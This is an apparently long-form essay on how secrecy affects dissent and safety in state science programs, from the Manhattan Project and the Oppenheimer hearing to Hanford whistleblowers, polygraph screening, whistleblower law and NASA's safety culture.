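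Many Asian American scientists believed that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ancestry. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said the same, but Energy Secretary Richardson denied it. In 2000 two associations of Asian American scholars urged scientists to boycott the laboratories, and that July the *New York Times* reported that Asian and Asian American scientists were avoiding jobs there. Officials' treatment of one cleared colleague had made these scientists less willing to apply, even though clearance rules did not exclude them.

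The laboratories also hired foreign-born researchers for unclassified work, and some of them later became citizens and weapons scientists. Restrictions and suspicion made that path less attractive. The effect of these pressures on hiring is hard to measure because technology companies were recruiting heavily in the same years.

In the summer of 2000, two computer disks containing weapons secrets disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos and turned up behind a copying machine. FBI agents questioned staff and polygraphed some of them. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, to investigate. They reported that the Wen Ho Lee case, the search for the disks and a wildfire that forced the town to evacuate had devastated morale and productivity. The search was only one of three causes, but the government could have controlled it.

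### Why polygraph screening fails

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the evidence on polygraphs in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It found that tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, could tell lies from truth much better than chance, though far from perfectly. But it judged the polygraph's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening," which tests a whole workforce for unknown spies.

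Its main argument depends on how rare spies are. Suppose that a laboratory tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the Council thought likely in practice. The examiners can treat mild reactions as a failure, which catches more spies, or count only strong reactions, which spares more honest people:

| Examiners' standard | Spies who fail | Honest staff who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
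|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

The strict standard catches 8 of the 10 spies, or 80 percent. It also fails 16 percent of the 9,990 honest staff, or 1,598 people, so only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy. The laboratory would have to investigate about a sixth of its workforce to find those eight, and it would still miss the other two. The lenient standard produces a manageable number of false accusations but lets eight of the ten spies pass.

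The same test is much more useful when there is good reason to suspect the people taking it. If 50 of 100 people tested under the strict standard are guilty, 40 guilty and 8 innocent people fail, so about 83 percent of those who fail are guilty. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but innocent people are a much smaller share of this group.

Supporters of polygraph screening argued that the tests could deter spies and lead to confessions. The Council agreed that they might, especially if people believed the tests worked, but found little evidence of the size of these effects. It also warned that officials could trust a passing result too much. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while spying.

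The Energy Department at first defended its polygraph screening program. Later in 2003, it proposed cutting the number of people subject to routine screening from about 20,000 to about 4,500. In 2006, it ended general screening and kept polygraphs mainly for random checks and cases with a specific cause for concern. By then, staff at the weapons laboratories had worked under the program for several years.

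### Inventions kept secret in the Second World War

The effects of secrecy are easier to measure among inventors than in laboratories, because the US Patent Office kept records of its secrecy orders. A July 1940 law allowed it to stop a patent application and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. During the war it issued orders on more than 11,000 applications, about one in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this episode to study how secrecy affected later innovation.

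Gross first compared companies that had received secrecy orders on many of their applications with those that had received them on few, and followed their patents from before the war to 1960. The heavily affected companies were more likely to stop patenting in the fields where they had received orders. The effect lasted through 1960 and was strongest among small firms and firms without wartime research contracts. Some of these companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a real change in research is more likely, because large firms could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet their patenting changed less.

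Officials had chosen the most important inventions to keep secret, so Gross studied the effect on later inventors by comparing long secrecy with short secrecy. The secrecy orders ended together, so an application from 1940 could stay hidden for about five years and one from early 1945 for only months. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than secret patents filed in 1940, relative to ordinary patents of the same type and year. Gross found no such pattern for applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret, so the review itself was probably not the cause.

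Much of the lost follow-on work would have been expected three or four years after the original application. After that the gap faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed a generation of inventions but did not make people permanently forget the ideas. At the chemical company Du Pont, technical terms from secret patents were almost absent from the product catalogs of 1944 and 1946, but not from later ones. The Patent Office did not require published patents to list citations until 1947, so the study misses some early follow-on work.

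Secrecy also kept the inventions out of public view, as the government wanted. New technical terms from secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new terms did until 1945, when their use jumped. Foreign governments could still have learned the secrets from spies, which this method cannot detect.

Patents from companies with wartime research contracts showed no measurable loss of later citations. These companies sold to the government and could ask permission to share a secret invention with others who needed it, particularly military suppliers. Most of the measured harm was to inventors outside the state program, who had to keep its secrets without access to its funding or researchers.

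## Dissent inside state programs

Secrecy limits what people in a program can know and whom they can tell when they think the program is going wrong. Dissent takes four main forms. Technical dissenters think a design will fail or a procedure is dangerous. Moral objectors think the work, or officials' planned use of it, is wrong even if it succeeds. Whistleblowers report danger or misconduct to someone outside the normal chain of command, such as an inspector, a member of Congress or a journalist. Political opponents reject the government's policies or the government itself.

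One person can do several of these things at once, but the legal consequences differ. American law protects many whistleblowers but gives much less protection to people who only disagree with a policy. Managers also confuse the categories, for example by treating an engineer's doubts about a design as disloyalty.

### Technical disagreement

In the spring of 1943, most senior scientists at Los Alamos expected to build the bomb as a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer argued for implosion. Many colleagues thought it impractical, but Oppenheimer let Neddermeyer run a small group to study it. When the plutonium gun failed in 1944, implosion became the laboratory's main task. By then Oppenheimer thought the work was going too slowly and had replaced Neddermeyer with the chemist George Kistiakowsky.

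Oppenheimer could easily tolerate this disagreement because a small research group delayed nobody. Managers find it harder to accept an objection that would stop a finished machine, as NASA's managers did when engineers opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986.

### The Franck Report

Many of the moral objections to using the atomic bomb came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Its scientists had finished most of their work by early 1945 and had time to think about what the Army would do with the results.

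On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and advisers, recommended using the atomic bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the physicist who supervised the Chicago laboratory, told its scientists. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group of seven under James Franck finished a reply by June 11, and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it.

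Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued mainly from the national interest. They said foreign physicists already knew the basic science, so secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years. Lasting safety would need an international agreement, and a country that had dropped an atomic bomb without warning would struggle to win others' trust. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the Allied nations. If no agreement was possible, they thought it even more important to wait, because the first explosion would start an arms race. They guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

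Franck took the report to Washington on June 12 to give it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the group had not considered how many lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

On June 16, the Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer, responded to the idea of a demonstration in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb, but concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also said they had no special competence in political and military questions. The Interim Committee agreed with their conclusion on June 21,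 according to OSTI, the Energy Department's information office.

Officials heard the proposal and rejected it, but Franck's group had no chance to reply. The four advisers all held leading positions in the project. Rabinowitch remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall."

After the war, Rabinowitch had to ask permission to publish the report. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the version published in May 1946 with an archival copy. Censors had required eight changes. Some concerned thorium, a possible source of bomb material, but others affected passages with no technical content, such as the argument that surprise use might destroy the chance of an agreement. The censors also blotted out a sentence expressing the scientists' fear that other nations might come to see the United States as a new Germany. Wellerstein could read it only by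 examining the physical document. The censors thus kept directly relevant political arguments out of Congress's debate over who should control atomic energy.

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start atomic research, tried to reach the president directly. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, the future Secretary of State, who refused to pass it on. Szilard then drafted a petition, dated July 3 and published as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, in which he asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. That draft drew 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard never submitted it.

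Szilard softened his request to win more support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated July 17, Szilard and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes what happened to Szilard's petition at the other sites. Wigner took it to Oak Ridge, where many people were willing to sign until the military stopped it, saying it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. Teller planned to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer argued that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller dropped the idea and later said he was ashamed of doing so.

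Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves held it until August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the Hiroshima bombing on August 6. Truman's advisers had already rejected similar arguments, so the petition would probably not have changed the decision even if it had been delivered. But the official channel let Groves, who had the most reason to stop the petition, decide when to pass it on.

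Compartmentalization also reduced the number of possible signers, because most of the project's workers did not know they were making a bomb. Those who did could not legally appeal to the public or to most of Congress. Secrecy therefore left Szilard with only one audience, and the Army controlled access to it.

Groves looked for ways to punish Szilard while the petition was still circulating. On July 4 he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, Frederick Lindemann, about a meeting with Szilard, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Nothing came of it. The evidence that other signers were punished is weaker. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two government lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date a person left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The museum reports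 that few signers kept working in the weapons industry, because many could not get clearances and others objected to the work. Some would have left anyway when the wartime project shrank, so nobody can say how many lost their careers for signing.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British scientists. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined the work because he feared a German bomb. At a private dinner in March 1944, he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

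The laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file was right that Rotblat had met someone in Santa Fe, which he had done with the permission of James Chadwick, the head of the British group. The rest was easy to refute because the agents had recorded dates and conversations that could not have happened. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

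Rotblat wrote this account some 40 years later, and Groves's remark rests on his memory. He could leave only because the project could spare him and Britain would take him back. The order to keep silent mattered more to the program than his departure, because colleagues who shared his doubts never heard his reasons while they could still act on them. The museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. That may be true, but the cover story would have hidden his reasons from anyone counting such departures, and similar stories could have hidden other cases.

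Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Others hoped to save American lives or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. All eight members who attended the October meeting advised against it.

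The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave technical and moral reasons for opposing development of the hydrogen bomb. Nobody knew how to ignite the fuel, and only a full test could show whether a design worked, though the members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and should never be produced. Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light," but tied the American decision to an international pledge not to build it.

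The majority also doubted that the Soviet Union would have such a weapon within a decade, but it tested one in 1955. Truman had heard the advice but ordered the program to go ahead in January 1950. Oppenheimer stayed on as chairman until 1952, so giving unwelcome advice did him little immediate harm.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

On December 23, 1953, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Oppenheimer that his security clearance had been suspended. According to Jaeggli's *Those Who Believed in Oppenheimer* (2023), Strauss gave him one evening to choose between resigning and defending himself at a hearing. Strauss had supported the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer had publicly humiliated him at a congressional session in 1949. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives and his lies to security officers, but the last was that he had obstructed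 development of the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard the case over Oppenheimer's security clearance in private for four weeks in the spring of 1954. Its members could read a 3,000-page FBI file that the defense could not see, and Strauss had ordered illegal wiretaps of Oppenheimer's telephones. Of the 40 witnesses, 28 strongly supported Oppenheimer. Groves defended his decision to appoint Oppenheimer but said he would not clear him under the rules of 1954. Teller called Oppenheimer loyal but testified that, if the question was one of wisdom and judgment, it would be wiser not to clear him.

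The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer on May 27. Its members found him loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but the majority objected to his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, among other things. The Commission upheld the decision four to one on June 29, the day before his clearance was due to expire.

Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him and influenced the security board, but the Atomic Energy Commission's majority denied relying on it. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, and wrote that he had "consistently placed himself outside the rules which govern others."

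There was some evidence against Oppenheimer. In 1943 he delayed reporting an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union, then invented a story to protect his friend Haakon Chevalier. He had dinner with Chevalier in Paris as late as December 1953. A security officer could reasonably have refused an unknown applicant with that record.

Henry Smyth, the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer, answered that officials had known about these matters for years and had never considered them disqualifying. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1954), Smyth called the Chevalier lie inexcusable but noted that it was 11 years old and that nothing similar had followed. Investigators had opened Oppenheimer's mail and monitored his calls for much of that time, and had found no sign that he had ever revealed a secret. Smyth wrote that the security system was "nothing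 to worship" and that the only purpose of a clearance was to protect secrets.

Smyth had the better argument about motive. Since Groves cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, the evidence of disloyalty had changed less than the politics, the rules and the number of people he had offended. The case also shows why withdrawing a clearance is a powerful way to suppress dissent. The Commission didn't employ Oppenheimer full time and could not dismiss him from his post at the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton, but it could end his influence on nuclear policy by denying him access to classified information.

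### The reaction at Los Alamos

Staff protested before the Commission made its final decision. On June 7 Fred Ribe, a physicist three years out of graduate school, sent nearly 3,000 mail stops at Los Alamos a petition warning that the board's reasoning would make it harder to recruit scientists for defense laboratories. The petition collected 282 signatures in a day, and more than 80 percent of the theoretical division signed. The Federation of American Scientists counted 492 signatures, more than half of the laboratory's scientific staff.

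The American Physical Society drafted one statement in case Oppenheimer was cleared and another in case he was not, and on June 12 it issued much of the second, according to Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026).

Strauss wrote to Ribe that the Commission did not want "yes men" and that no government scientist should slant advice for fear of being unpopular. He then visited Los Alamos, a trip that a local newspaper called "Operation Butter-Up." Scientists there told him that the hearing had caused a "very grave morale problem."

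Officials did not punish Ribe, who later led the laboratory's fusion research division. This suggests that the petition's hundreds of signatures protected the people who signed it, since the laboratory could not function without them. The petition did not save Oppenheimer's clearance, though, and nobody has measured whether Ribe was right about recruitment.

In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer, citing the bias and unfairness of the process. The reversal restored his reputation, but he had died in 1967, and it came far too late to reassure scientists who had seen what happened to him.

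### Andrei Sakharov

The Soviet government let Sakharov object in private for more than a decade, as he describes in his *Memoirs*. In November 1955, at a banquet celebrating the first test of a full-scale Soviet hydrogen bomb, he proposed a toast to the hope that such weapons would explode only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, replied with a crude joke. Sakharov took this to mean that scientists would make the weapons and others would decide how to use them.

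Sakharov calculated that fallout from atmospheric testing would eventually kill thousands of people for each megaton exploded. The authorities let him publish this in 1958, when the Soviet Union had stopped testing and wanted other countries to do the same. In July 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, a note opposing a new series of tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests at dinner and told him to leave politics to the politicians. The tests went ahead, and Sakharov continued to design weapons for them.

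One of Andrei Sakharov's proposals did succeed. He urged his minister to revive the idea of a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, which avoided the dispute over how to detect underground explosions. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963. Officials had listened to his advice, though it was probably only one influence among many.

The Soviet government's treatment of Andrei Sakharov changed when he addressed the public. In 1968 his essay on peace and intellectual freedom circulated in unofficial copies and appeared in the *New York Times*, and the government barred him from secret work. He became a leading defender of political prisoners. In 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he stayed until December 1986.

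Sakharov's usefulness gave him unusual freedom inside the program, and a less valuable scientist might not have survived the note to Khrushchev. He was also punished much more harshly than Oppenheimer, who kept his job, his home and his right to speak about anything not secret.

### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for American nuclear weapons and now holds millions of gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. The Energy Department hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, who worked for Bechtel's subcontractor URS, led about 100 scientists and engineers on the project. He worried that the plant's tanks would not mix the waste properly, which could let hydrogen build up and explode or let plutonium collect and start a chain reaction.

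Tamosaitis raised these concerns at a managers' meeting on July 1, 2010. The next day his managers removed him from the project, and he ended up in a basement office with little to do. On July 16 he became a whistleblower by writing to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that can investigate weapons sites and recommend changes but cannot order them.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents for *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011). It concluded that federal and contractor managers discouraged technical dissent, especially if it threatened the schedule or budget. Staff believed that people who persisted in an argument would be moved to other work, and they saw Tamosaitis's basement office as a reminder. One safety expert testified that employees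 would not use the official program for reporting concerns, and thought that the people running it would bury whatever they were told.

The investigators also found that managers had been slow to act on information about safety. In July 2009 a Bechtel study found that radioactive particles around Hanford would settle out of the air at 0.1 to 0.3 centimeters per second. The Energy Department told the project to assume 1.0 centimeter per second. Particles that settle slowly travel farther and reach more people, so the official figure understated the danger of an accident. Two senior federal safety and site officials testified that nobody had shown them the study. At a public hearing in October 2010, an expert witness declined to defend the official figure, and a senior department manager reprimanded the witness afterward.

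In August 2010 the project received a report that some plutonium particles in the waste could be larger than its safety calculations assumed. Nobody reviewed it until February 2011. Staff then concluded that they might no longer be able to rule out an accidental chain reaction.

The project was already tracking the technical problems that Tamosaitis listed, so his managers were not hiding a hazard that he alone had found. The Board did not judge whether they had retaliated against him, because that was a matter for other agencies. An Energy Department review had reported that most staff did not fear retaliation, but the Board gave this little weight because managers had escorted the staff to their interviews.

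The warnings led Energy Secretary Steven Chu to halt construction of the plant's two most troubled buildings and the department to order a full-scale test of the mixing system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). Chu met Tamosaitis in 2013 and criticized Hanford's safety culture. URS dismissed Tamosaitis a few months later.

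A whistleblower at URS, a contractor at the Hanford nuclear site, complained under the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers, according to Global Construction Review's *‘Vindicated’ nuclear whistleblower wins $4.1m settlement from URS*. A federal court dismissed his case, an appeals court revived it in November 2014, and the two sides settled for $4.1 million in August 2015, less than a year before the trial date, according to the engineering magazine ENR. The company that had bought URS denied that it had retaliated. Shelly Doss, an environmental specialist at another Hanford contractor, lost her job in 2011 after reporting violations. The Labor Department ordered her employer to take her back and pay $30,000.

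The Board closed its recommendation in July 2019, after eight years, finding that the department had dealt with the underlying causes, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019).

### American whistleblower protections

Protection depends on who employs the worker and whether the information is secret:

| Worker | Main protection | Who hears the complaint | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
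| Civil servant | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Office of Special Counsel, then the Merit Systems Protection Board | Disagreement with a lawful policy; public release of classified information |
| Nuclear contractor's employee | Energy Reorganization Act; Energy Department rules | Labor Department or Energy Department; in some cases a federal court | Employer often has far more money and time |
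| Anyone with a clearance | Presidential directive of 2012 and later laws | Inspectors general, who are internal watchdogs | No outside judge can normally decide whether revoking a clearance was justified |

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers civil servants who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross waste or mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Objecting to a lawful budget cut as foolish does not qualify, unless the cut creates such a danger. The No FEAR Act of 2002 also requires agencies to tell their staff about these rights, and NASA posts its notice under that title.

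The Constitution also gives civil servants some protection. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a public employer must have a strong enough reason to punish staff who speak as citizens on matters of public concern. The Supreme Court ruled in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that this protection does not cover statements employees make as part of their official duties. An engineer may therefore have more constitutional protection for a letter to a newspaper than for a memo to a manager, although whistleblower law may still cover the memo.

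Contractors' employees have had trouble using their rights. FEDweek reported that GAO found the Energy Department's complaint process difficult to navigate without a lawyer. The department dismissed one complaint because it was too vague, then dismissed a more detailed version because it described events differently. It had issued only two violation notices against contractors. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016) also found that many contractors had overstated how free their staff felt to speak up, in some cases using surveys that only about 5 percent of staff answered.

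People with clearances have the weakest position. They can take secret information to an inspector general or, through approved channels, to the congressional intelligence committees. If they give it to a journalist, they risk prosecution, and American courts have not accepted a public interest defense under the Espionage Act. Their agency can also revoke their clearance and then dismiss them because their job requires one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for such a revocation. The 2012 directive forbids agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation, but its enforcers are mostly officials of the same executive branch.

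### The open letters of 2025

On July 21, 2025, nearly 300 current and former NASA employees, more than half of them anonymous, sent acting administrator Sean Duffy an open letter, the Voyager Declaration. They dedicated it to astronauts who had died in NASA's accidents. They objected to staff losses, canceled missions and spending cuts that Congress had not approved, and they warned that planned changes would weaken NASA's independent safety oversight.

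The letter combined political opposition with a safety warning, and whistleblower law treats the two differently. NASA did not suspend the signers as a group in the following months. That September, Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that employees described a culture of fear at the agency, which would help explain the anonymous signatures. Congress later rejected most of the proposed cuts, though it had reasons besides the letter to do so.

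Other agencies reacted differently to similar letters. At the National Institutes of Health, director Jay Bhattacharya met some signers that summer, but the agency put Jenna Norton, one of the organizers, on leave in November. At the National Science Foundation, all but one of about 150 signers withheld their names. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put some signers on leave within days.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went furthest in punishing dissenters. Its staff published a "declaration of dissent" on June 30, and within a week the agency had placed about 140 signers on leave and begun an investigation. It later dismissed some and gave others short unpaid suspensions. Wagner (2026), in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, reported that seven of those dismissed had sued. They say that they signed as private citizens and that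 the agency picked them because they had fewer civil service protections than their colleagues. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, job protections determined which signers lost their jobs.

### Are private employees freer to object?

Ordinary civil servants are harder to dismiss than most private employees, so state control does not necessarily silence dissent. An American company can usually fire someone without giving a reason, unless the firing breaks a specific law, such as a ban on discrimination or retaliation. A federal employee who has completed probation normally gets written notice and reasons, a chance to reply and a right of appeal. The First Amendment also limits the government as an employer, but not private companies.

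Gary Brunson, the federal engineering chief at Hanford, wrote a memo in 2012 that listed 34 safety and engineering errors and recommended replacing Bechtel as the plant's designer. He left by his own choice. Tamosaitis, a private employee, made a narrower criticism and lost his post the next day. One would expect this difference from the law, though two cases cannot establish a general rule.

These protections rely on institutions that the government can weaken. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025, and for about six months later that year the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals. Early in 2026 the administration issued a rule that lets it move about 50,000 posts that influence policy into a category without the usual right of appeal. These could include the posts of some senior scientists who manage research.

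Private companies also use contracts to keep staff quiet. Nondisclosure terms protect trade secrets, and some companies forbid criticism as well. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they disparaged the company. The law limits such terms. In 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to get permission before discussing the investigations with outsiders. The regulator had no evidence that the wording had stopped anyone from reporting to it, but acted because the wording could stop people from doing so.

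Breaking a private confidentiality agreement usually leads to a lawsuit over money, while disclosing classified information can lead to prison, and the duty to keep it secret lasts for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had not submitted it for review, even though the government did not claim that it contained any secrets. A scientist at a contractor-run weapons laboratory may face the disadvantages of both systems, because the employer is private and the secrets belong to the state.

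## Safety culture and NASA's two shuttle disasters

Laws that protect dissenters do not make managers act on their concerns. Engineers objected to the launch that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and others worried about the damage that destroyed Columbia in 2003. In both cases, NASA's managers had already decided that the hazard was tolerable and expected the engineers to prove otherwise. Investigators of both accidents therefore examined the agency's safety culture as well as the individual decisions.

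### From Chernobyl to a definition

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during an electrical test. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna that operators had switched off safety systems and pulled out almost all the control rods, which slow the reaction. The agency's safety advisers found this plausible. In the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), they traced the accident to human behavior and wrote that plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as properly reviewed procedures.

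The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear plant safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The definition covers both the framework managers set up and how staff work within it. A later version, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), drops the reference to nuclear plants. Under either version, attention has to match the size of the danger, so an organization can work hard on safety and still fail if it neglects a serious hazard.

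In 1992 the IAEA's advisers revised their view of Chernobyl after new Soviet reports revealed a design flaw in the control rods. Pushing fully withdrawn rods back into the core could briefly speed up the reaction. Engineers had discovered this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody corrected it. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concluded that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. The advisers still thought the operators had acted badly, but they now put more of the blame on the design and on a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. The Soviet state had designed, run and inspected its own reactors, and its first account of the accident blamed the staff almost entirely.

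### Rules, records and surveys

An organization can have thorough rules, a clean accident record and encouraging survey results without having a good safety culture. Rules cover the dangers their authors foresaw, and staff can follow them mechanically. The IAEA's advisers also wanted people to use judgment and understand what they were doing. Feynman had made much the same argument at Oak Ridge when he refused to give the plant's engineers instructions without reasons.

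When accidents are rare, a run of safe flights is weak evidence that a program is safe. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between the two disasters without losing a shuttle. Over the whole program, it lost two in 135 flights, or about 1.5 percent. At that rate, luck alone would produce 87 safe flights in a row more than a quarter of the time (0.985^87 ≈ 0.27). Long runs of success can also make an organization less careful. Polidoro (2016), in *On Challenger anniversary we need to remember lessons*, argues that a lull in visible failures lets NASA's attention shift to costs and schedules.

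Surveys and interviews record what people are willing to say, and most people know which answers are expected. NASA told the Columbia accident investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but this did not match reality, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* explains that Edgar Schein, who studied organizational culture, advised investigators to look for such conflicts between stated values and actual behavior. For example, they could check what managers did the last time a safety test threatened a deadline.

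The IAEA's advisers could not observe attitudes directly, so they similarly proposed looking for visible signs of them, such as whether safety staff report to senior managers. They expected every plant to reply, "But this is what we do already," so they wrote detailed questions for organizations to ask themselves. Nobody has turned these signs into an agreed scale. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, notes that there is still no universal definition of the term.

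Serious accidents are also too rare to show whether organizations with good scores have fewer of them. After an accident, investigators know the outcome and can nearly always find signs of a bad culture, but they seldom look for the same signs at similar organizations that had no accident. Blaming the culture is circular if the accident is the main evidence that the culture was bad. NASA's records are valuable because they show what managers knew, and how they classified it, years before each shuttle was lost.

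### Normal accidents and high reliability

Scholars disagree about how much a good culture can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for recovery. Perrow classified organizations by both properties:

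| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Post office | University |

The parts of a university often interact in surprising ways, but people can usually fix a mistake there before it spreads. In a nuclear plant, small failures can combine and spread within minutes. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. Perrow also thought such plants needed contradictory forms of management, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises, but tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses.

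Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, believed that some organizations did both. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power utility and the Navy's aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, and called them high reliability organizations. On a carrier's flight deck, officers normally gave orders by rank. When flying became intense, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Several people watched each landing independently, so one could catch another's mistake.

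Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow did not predict how often accidents would happen, so a long safe period does not contradict him. The Berkeley group chose organizations that already had good records and did not show that organizations with the same habits always stay safe.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared high reliability theory with Perrow's theory by studying American nuclear weapons operations during the Cold War. The military had money, discipline and many backup systems, and it had never set off a weapon or started a war by accident. High reliability theory predicted that the archives would contain few serious close calls and clear evidence that officers learned from them, while Perrow's theory predicted many close calls, some of them caused by safety devices.

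Sagan found many such incidents. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an Air Force base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear. This set off sabotage alarms at other bases. The wrong alarm rang at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them before takeoff. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide incidents like this or blame junior staff, and that secrecy kept other units from learning about them.

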